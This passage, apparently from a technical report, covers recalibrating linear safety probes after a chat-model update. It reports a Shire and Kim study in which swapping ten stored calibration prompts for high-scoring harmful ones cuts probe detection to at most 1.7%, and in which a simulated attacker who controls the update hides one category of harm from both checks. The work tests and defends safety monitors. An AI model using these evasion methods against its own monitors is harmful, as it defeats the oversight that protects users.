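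An operator who has kept those prompts can easily fix this by scoring them with the new model and setting the threshold again. Doing so brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first group, with no new labels. But it also gives attackers a reason to tamper with the stored prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% limit, ten may score at or above the threshold. When Shire and Kim replaced ten stored prompts with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest, those ten accounted for all the allowed false positives. This raised the threshold so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

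A correct false-positive rate doesn't guarantee recall either. Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the probe to miss one category of harm. The attack worked in three of five attempts for one of three categories, without triggering either check. A test on labelled harmful prompts from each category caught the attack, but they added the test afterwards and no attacker had tried to evade it. Operators should therefore keep labelled harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, and look at recall by category.

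These results are for linear probes. A separate text guard such as Llama Guard has its own weights, so replacing the chat model doesn't change the guard's score for a given text. However, the new model may write responses unlike those in the original test. Updating the guard does change its scores, so every measurement in the table then needs repeating.

Shire and Kim did not test attackers who write new prompts, so their study doesn't show how an update affects adaptive recall. An operator can recheck the clean row and the false-positive rate within minutes of an update, but the adaptive row needs a new search. Replaying the old attack texts is quicker, but the earlier search tuned them to the previous version's scores, so the result belongs in the transferred row.
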